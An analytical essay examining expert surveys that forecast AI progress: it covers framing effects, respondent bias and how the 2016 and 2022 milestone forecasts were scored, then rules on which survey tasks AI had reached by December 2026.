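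A second possible explanation is the order of the questions. People who answered the FAOL question had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought to mind obstacles that a question about "every task" did not. The preprint also lists two possible misreadings, based on the organizers' test interviews. Respondents may have associated physical work with occupations but not with tasks, or taken FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers.

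The dates for single occupations help narrow down the possible explanations. In 2023, the pooled dates for surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Physical work could explain the result for surgeons, but AI research involves very little of it. Both results would fit if respondents gave later dates when they pictured a real job, or if they confused when AI could do a job with when it would be adopted.

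The dates for tasks are not fully consistent either. The pooled forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away, three years later than the forecast for machines that outperform people at everything. This suggests that the group's answers did not reflect a single view of the future, though no individual researcher necessarily contradicted himself, because the organizers gave different questions to different random groups.

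Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and pools the answers. His median method then gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. One of his reasons for pooling is that readers pick the number they like. He checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both dates. A combined figure would make this harder to do, but it would also hide how strongly the answer depends on the wording, which may be the more important finding.

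### How much an unstable answer is worth

A critic could argue that if a change of wording moves the forecast by decades, respondents probably had no forecast beforehand and made one up from whatever the question suggested, so the survey doesn't measure beliefs at all. Adamczewski mentions a version of this view, that expert opinion on the subject is "undefined or unstable." Grace and colleagues largely accept the evidence for it. They write that large framing effects suggest that even the pooled answer to a question is not an accurate guide, and that respondents disagree so widely that few of them can be close to the truth.

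They reply that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, as it has been in other contexts, and that AI researchers know the technology and how it has progressed. AI Impacts adds that governments deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology already rely on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones. It recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and not acting on the exact numbers.

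Averaging reduces only some kinds of error. If some people guess too early and others too late for unrelated reasons, their mistakes partly cancel, and a larger sample helps. A framing effect pushes everyone who sees the same wording in the same direction, so a larger sample doesn't remove it. No date is within eight years of both 17 and 34, so at least one of the two halves of the HLMI sample was off by more than eight years. The narrow confidence bands that Grace and colleagues draw around their pooled curves don't include this kind of error, because they show only how precisely the survey measured the average answer to these particular questions.

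Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates, because the organizers used the same framings each time, so a constant bias would largely cancel out. For HLMI, even the framing that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. The ranking of the tasks is probably also more reliable than the dates, since every task went through the same procedure.

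A third way of asking the question gave a result close to the HLMI date. The organizers asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then extended that rate in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. Most respondents also said that progress had sped up, which would make 19 years too long. These answers support the HLMI date only modestly, because the areas of AI research don't cover every human task.

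### Who replied

Averaging also can't correct for a skewed group of respondents. The 15% response rate in 2023 is not unusual for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggests a rate of around 10% for an invitation list as long as theirs. A low rate doesn't skew the results if the people who reply think like those who don't. The organizers tried to make this more likely by offering everyone the $50 reward, which had substantially raised the response rate in a pilot, and by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it.

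The organizers also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among those who had replied as among those who hadn't, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Neither difference seems to have affected the HLMI date much, but the shortage of industry researchers could matter more for a question like Python, because people at companies then building code models may have known more than academics. Geography produced the clearest bias in timing. Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. By a rough calculation, correcting for this would make the pooled date about a year earlier, a much smaller difference than the 17 years between the two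 framings.

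## How the survey forecasts scored up to 2023

In 2023, Patrick Levermore and Scott Alexander, writing in Asterisk, both graded the milestone forecasts and found that the researchers who answered in 2016 had done well. Alexander also graded the 2022 survey and found that its respondents had done much worse, even though they were similar researchers answering the same questions with six more years of progress to go on.

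### Ten milestones against an expected nine

Levermore used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities half of the 2016 sample, because nobody could yet check the other half's answers. He compared the probabilities for 5.5 years after the survey with what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023, which allowed labs a year to demonstrate a task.

He judged that AI had reached ten of the 32 milestones. AI could win at poker, group images of unfamiliar objects, turn footage of a scene into video from a new angle, transcribe speech, sort very long lists, write simple Python and explain its moves in a computer game. It could also answer easily searched factual questions, open-ended factual questions and questions with no settled answer.

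| Probability the 2016 medians gave by the cutoff | Milestones | Happened, on Levermore's rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore assumed a typical probability for each group and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Drawing straight lines between their 10%, 50% and 90% dates gives almost the same total, 9.2.

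The survey forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore thinks he was a little unfair to the forecasts when he rounded them down. Rounding down worsened their score on the Python milestone but improved it on milestones that had not been reached, such as beating the best players at the video game Angry Birds. Using straight lines for all 32 milestones instead gives a score of 0.22, so the rounding made very little difference overall.

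Another version of the same post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), gives a score of 0.19. Levermore changed two rulings between the versions. He decided that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players and that it could explain its moves in a game, so the number of milestones counted as met stayed at ten. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 either way. The researchers had given AI only a 10% chance of explaining its moves, so the squared error for that milestone rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 milestones, this increase accounts for the whole 0.025 difference between the two scores.

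Other judgments about which milestones were reached could change the score just as easily. Levermore was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. If five more had been reached, all from the 10% group, the score would have been 0.34; with three fewer, it could have been as low as 0.14.

### Would earlier or later dates have done better?

To test whether the researchers' forecasts were generally too early or too late, Levermore multiplied or divided all their predicted waiting times by the same factor and scored the results.

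| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times as short | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times as short | 0.29 |

He takes this as a slight reason to trust the survey's unresolved forecasts, and to doubt estimates more than 1.5 times nearer or further away. However, changing two rulings could close the gap between the scores of 0.21 and 0.26. With straight lines between the medians, the scores are 0.23 for the longer waits, 0.22 for the original waits and 0.25 for the shorter waits.

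The test also can't detect errors that cancel each other out. Levermore judged that text generation and coding had moved faster than the researchers expected, while game playing and robotics had moved more slowly. Making every forecast earlier would improve the first group but worsen the second. The researchers' individual dates could still be inaccurate even though they had no strong overall bias towards early or late dates.

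A score of 0.21 is evidence of very little knowledge of which milestones would come first. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met, but had no idea which, would give each a 28% chance and score 0.22. Levermore also reassigned the researchers' forecasts to the milestones at random and got a score of 0.31, which he reads as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest. But he shuffled the forecasts only once. The average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts.

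Levermore warned that he had written the post quickly, and that accuracy over five years might be weak evidence of accuracy over thirty. He thought it was probably too early to judge the experts' accuracy well.

### Six early and six late

Alexander used the same medians but compared dates instead of probabilities. He counted six milestones that arrived before the median year and six that arrived late, and saw no bias toward optimism or pessimism. The even split depends partly on how he counted, since the years in his table make eight milestones late if a miss of a year or less counts.

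The early arrivals raise a different problem, because all six had a median forecast year of 2026. Nine other milestones with the same median had not yet happened, but it was too soon to count them as late.

The forecast for a high-school history essay impressed Alexander most. The median respondent in 2016 expected AI to write a good one in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year, which he calls "mind-boggling" accuracy. It looks much more like luck in the detailed figures from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reanalyzed the 2016 answers. Twenty people gave dates for the essay. A quarter of them said four years or less and a quarter said ten or more, so another twenty researchers could easily have produced a median a year or two away from seven. The 22 people who were asked for probabilities by fixed years gave medians of only 25% by 2026 and 50%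 by 2036. Judged by their answers, the essay arrived much earlier than expected.

### The 2022 forecasts

For the second survey, Alexander found nine milestones that had come earlier than the median forecast and none that had come later.

| Milestone | Year reached, according to Alexander | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
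| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2021 | Mid-2020 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Sort very long lists | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions | 2022 | 2021 | Mid-2026 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
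| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

The absence of late milestones is uninformative, because the earliest median in the 2022 survey was 2024 and none could have been late by 2023. Alexander's stronger evidence is that eight of the nine milestones came before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance. He describes this as falling outside their 90% confidence interval, but the range between a 10% date and a 90% date is an 80% interval. If respondents had given every milestone a 10% chance by mid-2023, they would have expected about three of the 32 by then.

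His count may be too low. He marked transcription and video from a new angle as achieved in his grading of the 2016 survey, but as still open in the 2022 table. Grading them consistently would either raise the count of early milestones to eleven or remove two achieved milestones from his grading of the 2016 survey.

### Questions about things that had already happened

Three of the nine milestones had happened before the 2022 survey began. The clearest case is poker, where in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at Texas hold 'em, including a World Series of Poker champion. The median respondent in 2022 still put that milestone five years in the future. Respondents also put grouping images and writing Python about three years away, although Alexander dates both to 2021.

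These questions may have been unfair, because people normally assume that a question about when something will happen is about something that hasn't happened yet. A researcher who remembered Pluribus might have decided that the organizers must mean a harder task and given a date for that. Only a few respondents answered zero.

Alexander answers this objection with five milestones that he and his fellow judges ruled ChatGPT had met. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the survey closed, so no public achievement could have confused respondents. They had treated these tasks like any other hard problem, predicting waits of about four to ten years. The waits Alexander lists match the five milestones that the table dates to 2022.

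This is a good argument against the claim that trick questions caused the whole failure, but it doesn't explain the poker answer as well. Failing to foresee a product OpenAI had not announced is a different mistake from not knowing about a result published three years earlier, and the two may have different causes. The five milestones are also far from independent, since one system met them all. Sorting is the most doubtful of the five, because the task requires a system to learn to sort lists much longer than any it trained on, and a chatbot's ability to sort is weak evidence of that.

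Researchers in an earlier survey also expected a milestone to take several years when it was months away. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked them when AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, and their pooled answer gave an even chance by 2024. Five or six months later, DeepMind announced Agent57, which Zhang and colleagues count as having reached the milestone.

### Which tasks would come first

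The 2022 forecasts gave little guidance about which milestones AI would reach first. Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon respondents expected AI to do a task and whether it had done it, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship. The median forecast was 2027 both for the nine tasks he marked as done and for the 23 he marked as open.

Some of this weakness comes from the data. Half of the 32 medians were exactly 2027, so respondents had barely ranked those tasks, and the 23 tasks still open had no order of arrival to compare with the forecasts.

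The result also depends on what labs chose to work on. Respondents in both 2016 and 2022 expected Angry Birds to be among the first tasks AI would achieve, but it had not done so by 2023. Zhang and colleagues note that university groups with modest computing resources had won most of the yearly Angry Birds competitions, and that no large company seemed to have tried. Respondents were judging only feasibility, so they may have been right. But the competition's organizers suspected that deep learning was badly suited to the game, in which case the forecast was wrong.

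### Platt's law and the receding dates

Alexander suggests that many respondents chose a time span that sounded reasonable instead of forecasting in the usual sense. He starts from Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that people always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. Thirty years is near enough to interest the listener and far enough off that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. For smaller tasks, Alexander thinks people may choose a shorter span that sounds right for something hard but possible. If that span is six years, they will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. A breakthrough in 2023 would then make the 2016 group look prescient and the 2022 group look foolish, though both reasoned the same way.

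If people always name the same distance into the future, every date should have moved six years later between the two surveys, whereas if they hold to a date, it should not have moved at all. The median milestone moved three years later, which Alexander describes as about halfway between the two. The mean shift was only about one year later, because three distant milestones moved much earlier: proving publishable theorems by 29 years, matching the best Putnam contestants by 24 years, and writing a bestseller by 14 years.

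Grace and colleagues found the same drift with pooled curves instead of medians. They report that, compared with the 2016 survey, forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later and 3 had moved earlier.

A forecast date can move later for good reasons, however. Five of the milestones that moved later had 2016 medians no later than 2022 and, on Alexander's rulings, had not happened, so respondents had little choice but to move them. More generally, suppose someone thinks a breakthrough is equally likely in any coming year and has a 50% chance of happening within ten years. If six years pass without the breakthrough or any relevant news, they should still give it a 50% chance within the next ten years. Their forecast follows Platt's law exactly, but they have made no mistake. This reasoning fits the 2022 forecasts poorly because there had been a great deal of relevant news by then.

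Round numbers explain another part of the drift. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years, and in 2022, 16 were five years. Eight milestones went from ten years to five, which moved their dates from 2026 to 2027. A researcher who still expected them in 2026 would have said four years in 2022, and rounding that up to five produces the one-year slip. This supports Alexander's view that people pick from a few familiar distances, but not that they keep the same one. The dates for twelve other milestones did move at least five years later, as a fixed distance would predict.

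Forecasts on the larger questions fit a constant distance less well. Grace and colleagues report that the pooled date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. The date for full automation of labor moved from 2136 to 2164, a much longer delay than a constant distance would cause. Between 2022 and 2023, the average task date moved a year earlier, although more than a year had passed. This suggests that a sufficiently visible advance could change how respondents forecast.

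### The same researchers, three years later

Most people who answered in 2022 had not answered in 2016, so a change in the forecasts does not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues provides a separate check, because they went back to all 352 respondents from 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to earlier answers about high-level machine intelligence, for which they kept the original definition.

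| Forecast for high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled date for an even chance (49 people) | 2062 | 2076 |
| Median wait for an even chance, fixed probabilities (27 people) | 47 years | 40 years |
| Median chance within 20 years, fixed years (22 people) | 10% | 4% |
| Median chance within 40 years, fixed years (22 people) | 22% | 10% |

The pooled date moved 14 years later in little more than three years, but the change was not statistically significant in so small a group. The two halves of the group moved in opposite directions. People who named dates shortened their median wait by seven years, which made their median date about four years earlier. People who gave probabilities became more pessimistic, and the change in their answers alone was significant (p = 0.03). Neither half predicted the same wait as before, so these results give Platt's law little support.

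When Zhang and colleagues averaged the curves using the 2016 survey's method, the recontacted researchers' forecast dates had moved later for 12 of the 18 shorter-term milestones. Each comparison uses answers from between one and ten people. The wording had also changed from "feasible" to "achieved and made public," which should push dates later even if nobody had changed their mind.

In the survey's main sample, which consisted of newly contacted authors, whether the forecasts moved earlier or later depends on how individual answers are combined. Zhang and colleagues prefer to take the median of each parameter of the individual gamma curves and draw one curve from those medians. With that method, 13 of 18 milestones are forecast earlier than in 2016, but with the 2016 survey's own method, 11 are forecast later. With both methods, the forecasts for theorems, the Putnam competition and the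 bestseller moved more than a decade earlier, as Alexander found for 2022. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about these three, though chance may have exaggerated the size of the change. Only 15 to 18 people had given dates for each in 2016, and unusually distant medians from groups that small tend to move closer in a repeat survey.

### Luck, judging and who answered

Luck probably explains much of the 2016 survey's good result. Alexander credits ChatGPT with five of the ten milestones that Levermore counted as met, and OpenAI released it about three months before the grading. Without those five, the total would have been five against an expected nine, and the researchers would have looked too optimistic. Their Brier score would have improved to 0.14, though, because they had given most milestones low probabilities and fewer would have happened. In an earlier count, as of January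 1, 2022, Zhang and colleagues found that two of the milestones they tracked had been met. The 2016 forecasts implied about four, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The release of ChatGPT therefore made the 2016 forecasts look accurate and the 2022 forecasts look very inaccurate. Neither result is as strong as evidence from many separate tests. But chance doesn't explain why respondents in 2022 put the poker milestone five years away, because AI had already reached it when they answered.

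Different judges would also have reached different totals. Zhang and colleagues count the Atari milestone as met in 2020, while Levermore and Alexander both mark it as unmet in 2023. Levermore and Alexander disagree only on the history essay in grading the 2016 survey, but they had discussed their rulings with each other, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A strict judge could reject several of the ChatGPT milestones, which would shrink the 2022 failure considerably. Poker would still count as met, because Alexander's judges all accepted Pluribus, as did Zhang and colleagues.

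The effect of the turnover in respondents is harder to assess. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people in the 2022 survey had also answered in 2016, according to Alexander. But the organizers recruited both groups in much the same way, so there is no obvious reason to think the second was less informed. The small number of answers per task in 2016 matters more. Zhang and colleagues report that each set of fixed-probabilities answers they reanalyzed came from 10 to 26 people, few enough that the median could land on the right year, or miss it by several, by chance alone.

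Specialization may explain the poker answer better than any of these explanations. A conference author who works on computer vision or robot arms has no professional reason to follow game-playing programs, and may never have thought about the milestone before taking the survey. Such a person might naturally answer "about five years" for a task that sounds hard, even if it has already been done.

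## Where the survey's 39 tasks stand at the end of 2026

In October 2023, the pooled forecast was an even chance that AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics by 2050. Three years later, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known problem of that kind. AI has also achieved, or probably achieved, several other tasks that researchers expected to be among the last of the 39. It is still hard to judge whether AI has achieved some tasks they expected much sooner, such as beating the best players at Angry Birds.

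The tasks are hard to judge mostly because of the word "feasible." A task counts as feasible once a leading lab could do it in under a year. A public success that fits the wording is therefore enough to settle the question, but the lack of one tells us very little, because labs don't attempt everything they could do. If nobody has clearly demonstrated a task, the fairest ruling is usually "unresolved," unless there is good reason to think a year's work would not be enough.

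### A long-unsolved problem

As Grace and colleagues word the task, the system gets a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to "solve one without more input from humans." In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The system may choose whichever problem turns out to be easiest, so the task is less demanding than solving a particular one.

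The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann thought it very likely that all the zeros in a certain strip lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to a known estimate.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the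 hypothesis, and several independently written programs had checked the logic. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own checks at the University of Waterloo also finished without errors.

Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof well. Alpöge did not fully understand it when he released it, and a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. This doesn't affect the ruling, because the survey required only a solution.

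### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The Riemann proof does not meet the condition about human input. Alpöge had hoped since his student days to work on this problem and had learned a wide range of tools for it. By his own account, he chose the approach of combining two ideas that had worked in a much simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the part of number theory where they might work again.

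The strategy derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related hypothesis about equations over finite number systems. Stepanov built a function that vanishes many times at every solution of the equation. The function can vanish only a limited number of times in total, so the more often it vanishes at each solution, the fewer solutions there can be. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing repeatedly at one point, so the new proof needed a substitute.

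Claude supplied much of that substitute, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Each lift turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another and stands in for one extra vanishing. Claude proposed using about √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, and Alpöge expected this suggestion to astound other mathematicians. He did not know this area well and says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

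The model did much of the mathematics, probably including most of the technical part, but an expert had picked the approach and stayed involved. The timeline Claude compiled for him begins on October 6, more than six weeks before the release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays the journalist Konstantin Kakaes's description of the work as months of repeated, expert-guided effort. The proof does not meet the survey's condition because it took so much further input.

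It is harder to say whether Claude could have managed without Alpöge. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) thinks Alpöge may be better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI, but does not know how much of this is due to skill rather than access to better models and more computing power. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member had challenged an unreleased version of Claude to take on the Riemann hypothesis, and that it had failed. Alpöge's direction may have made the difference in the autumn, but the second effort also lasted longer and may have used a stronger model.

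### Results with less human help

The survey's task requires only one solved problem, so a result other than the Riemann proof could also qualify. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the result. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem, which the survey would allow because its system also gets its problems from people. Alpöge thanked the model for working during the World Cup final, which suggests he did little steering. If so, this result fits the survey's wording much better than the Riemann proof does, but his message doesn't show what he typed while the model worked.

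An internal OpenAI model solved a second Millennium problem in September. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. As Quanta Magazine explains, the prize version lets an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller, act on the fluid, provided that the force is mathematically well behaved. The model proved that a flow with such a force can break down after a finite time.

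People dispute how the model got there. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same version of the problem with Alpöge, and he argued that a model given only the problem statement would not find that route in a few days. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all allegations about the proof's origins. The disagreement concerns exactly the condition at issue here, so this result is a poor test of it. (Buckmaster and Alpöge have since found a stronger solution, which they announced on the same day as the Riemann proof, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.)

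The best evidence about autonomy comes from less famous results. OpenAI released 377 of them in October. Torres, again citing Kakaes, notes that most came from a single prompt, which is what the survey's wording permits. Claude agents had also worked almost alone on a very large project that August, translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so it doesn't count as an unsolved problem, but the project makes it more plausible that a model could complete a long argument without help.

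A leading lab could very probably do the survey's task now, since it would have a year, many problems to choose from and models that have already solved some of the hardest. It is still uncertain whether anyone has clearly shown a model solving a long-standing problem from the list without help.

### How surprising this was

The 2050 date was a median, so it allowed for an earlier arrival. Grace and colleagues do not print the early part of the curve, but if the curve is exponential, a median of 27 years implies about an 8% chance of arrival by December 2026. One event with that probability would not discredit a forecaster.

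Other people also failed to foresee the proof, even shortly before it appeared. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis as no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Yudkowsky also points out that AI's earlier successes could have been famous problems that happened to suit it. That explanation is less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, which people had singled out in advance. In this respect the proof goes beyond the survey's milestone, which would have let the system pick an easier problem.

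### Contest problems and publishable theorems

AI has met the survey's Putnam milestone, which requires performing as well as the best human entrants in the math competition. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the top student scored 90. Axiom Math then solved all twelve problems from the December 2025 contest with proofs that Lean checked, though some took longer than contestants are allowed. The median respondent in 2016 expected the milestone to be met in 2051, according to the table in Asterisk.

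The task on publishable theorems requires a system to come up with theorems worthy of a top journal and to prove them "routinely and autonomously." OpenAI's October release is good evidence that a system can prove such theorems routinely and autonomously, even if only some of the 377 results would interest a top journal.

The failed August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis bears on the third. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Anthropic reports that Claude raised this to 67.2%. The staff member had asked for something else, so the model had to some extent found its own theorem. But the paper, which names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument, also records that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation.

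A lab could presumably have a model propose conjectures, try to prove them and keep the best. This would require some way to judge which theorems are interesting, and a strict grader might still object on that point. The milestone is probably met, about two decades before its 50% year of 2045.

### Software and AI research

Grace and colleagues added the software and AI research tasks in 2023, and each must run without further human input. The first is to build a website that takes payments, including the pages customers see, the server code and a secure link to a payment system. Developers normally connect a site to a payment company such as Stripe instead of handling card numbers themselves. The task is met, because by 2025 commercial AI tools were building working online shops this way from a written description. A person still has to open the payment account, but that is arguably part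 of the specifications the system gets.

The survey's fine-tuning task requires an AI system to download an open language model and give it extra training to improve its score on a chosen benchmark. PostTrainBench, a test released in December 2025, gives coding agents ten hours and one powerful graphics processor to do nearly the same job. The best agents raised the scores of small open models, although they usually did worse than the companies that made them. The survey requires only an improvement, so this task is met too.

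Respondents thought finding and patching a security flaw in a widely used open-source program would be harder, and on the 2023 chart it comes after both the Putnam competition and a robot outrunning the fastest people. In August 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that do this without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The teams had spent two years building these systems, but the task still counts as met because the survey allows a lab to build whatever it needs. General coding agents have also become much stronger since then.

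Replicating a machine-learning study is more doubtful. In April 2025, OpenAI released PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce recent conference papers from scratch, without the original code. The best agent earned 21% of the available marks, while researchers with or studying for a doctorate reached 41% on a smaller set of papers after two days of work. The agent's score was clearly too low, but the survey uses a less demanding standard, the ML Reproducibility Challenge, which lets participants test a paper's central claims without repeating every experiment. Coding agents now handle much longer jobs than they could in early 2025, so a lab could probably meet that standard for many papers. However, "a study" might mean any study the grader picks, and some studies need more computing power than even a generous grader would supply.

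The last task is to turn a one-sentence research question into a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. In 2025, the startup Intology got a paper by its AI system Zochi accepted into the main program of ACL, the leading conference on language technology. Staff helped with figures and formatting. The company also chose which work to submit, so one acceptance shows that the system could produce such a paper, but not how often. The survey does not specify a success rate, so the task as worded is probably met. The forecast had been 2042.

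### Songs and stories

The music tasks are difficult to grade because people have to listen and judge. One is to produce a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new song by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos reported that 97% of 9,000 people had failed to tell AI-made tracks from human ones. These were ordinary listeners, and the test did not involve imitating a particular artist. A devoted Taylor Swift fan is harder to fool. Still, if a model can already make convincing songs, a year of training on one singer's recordings would probably be enough.

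Legal risk may explain the lack of a direct test better than technical limits do. The major record companies sued the two leading AI music services, Suno and Udio, in 2024, and a company that released a perfect imitation of a living star would risk another lawsuit. Respondents were told to ignore whether a lab would choose to do the task, so legal risk should not count against feasibility.

The Top 40 task requires a system to output a complete song good enough to reach the chart. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk," a song by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads. Few people still buy downloads, so a few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart, which is much easier than entering the main one. Chart positions also depend on promotion and fame, so a song could be good enough and still not chart. The milestone is unresolved, though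 it seems more likely than not that AI has met it.

Writing a bestselling story has the same problem, and a novel is also much longer. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) found that expert readers preferred passages by models trained on a particular author's books to passages in that author's style by trained human writers. The passages were at most about 450 words long, so the study did not test plot or character over hundreds of pages. A short story would also count for the survey's task, but few short stories become bestsellers on their own.

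### Games with awkward conditions

AI had beaten the best humans at chess and Go well before 2023, so the game tasks that remained on the list had unusual restrictions. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active StarCraft II players, but it received much of its information directly from the game software. The survey's task requires a system to play using only video of the screen and win at least half its games against the very best players. Models have become far better at interpreting video since 2019. A lab could perhaps combine that ability with AlphaStar's methods within a year, though this is an inference.

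In the Go task, the system may train on only as many games as a top professional has played, about 50,000 by the survey's estimate. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol after 4.9 million games against itself, almost a hundred times that limit. The task's wording leaves unclear whether a modern language model could use the great deal it has read about Go, as people learn from books and teachers as well as games.

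The 2023 survey's forecast date for Angry Birds was so early that it is one of the few tasks that could already be overdue. It would be surprising if a leading lab could not solve it within a year if it started today, though respondents have thought the same since 2016.

### Robots that run and robots that fold

Robots have progressed unevenly. One of the survey's tasks is to beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets. In April 2025, the fastest humanoid robot in a Beijing half-marathon took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot built by the phone maker Honor finished the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, while the human road record for that distance is 12 minutes and 49 seconds. A half-marathon on a prepared course isn't quite the same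 test, but a robot that can hold that speed for four times the distance could probably win the 5 km race.

Folding laundry has gone more slowly. The system has to match the median clothing-store employee in both quality and speed. In 2025, the startup Dyna Robotics reported that its robot had folded napkins for 24 hours with a success rate above 99%, at about 60% of a person's pace. Flat, identical napkins are easier to fold than a heap of shirts, trousers and dresses, so robots were still well short of the standard in 2025. They have improved since, and a year of concentrated work may have closed the gap, but whether it has is uncertain.

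The LEGO task covers *any* set, including models with thousands of small pieces that must fit together precisely, and the robot can't have special hardware for it. Wiring a new house is harder still, because the robot would have to move around an unfamiliar building, pull cable through walls and make safe connections, all from a one-sentence instruction. Of all the tasks here, this one seems the safest to rule "probably unmet".

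### Eighteen rulings

The approximate dates below are based on where each task falls on Grace and colleagues' chart between tasks with known dates. One of those is writing a bestseller, which AI Impacts puts at about 2030.

| Task | 50% year in the 2023 survey | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a payment website | By 2028 | Met | Commercial AI tools, 2025 |
| Fine-tune a language model | By 2028 | Met | PostTrainBench, 2025 |
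| Match the best Putnam entrants | About 2030–2033 | Met | DeepSeek and Axiom Math, 2025 |
| Find and patch a security flaw | About 2030–2033 | Met | DARPA contest, 2025 |
| Song in a given artist's style | By 2028 | Probably met | Deezer and Ipsos, 2025 |
| Win a 5 km race as a humanoid robot | About 2030–2033 | Probably met | Beijing half-marathon, 2026 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | Probably met (doubtful) | PaperBench, 2025, and later progress |
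| Write a machine-learning paper | 2042 | Probably met (doubtful) | Intology's ACL paper, 2025 |
| Publishable theorems | 2045 | Probably met | Torres; Anthropic |
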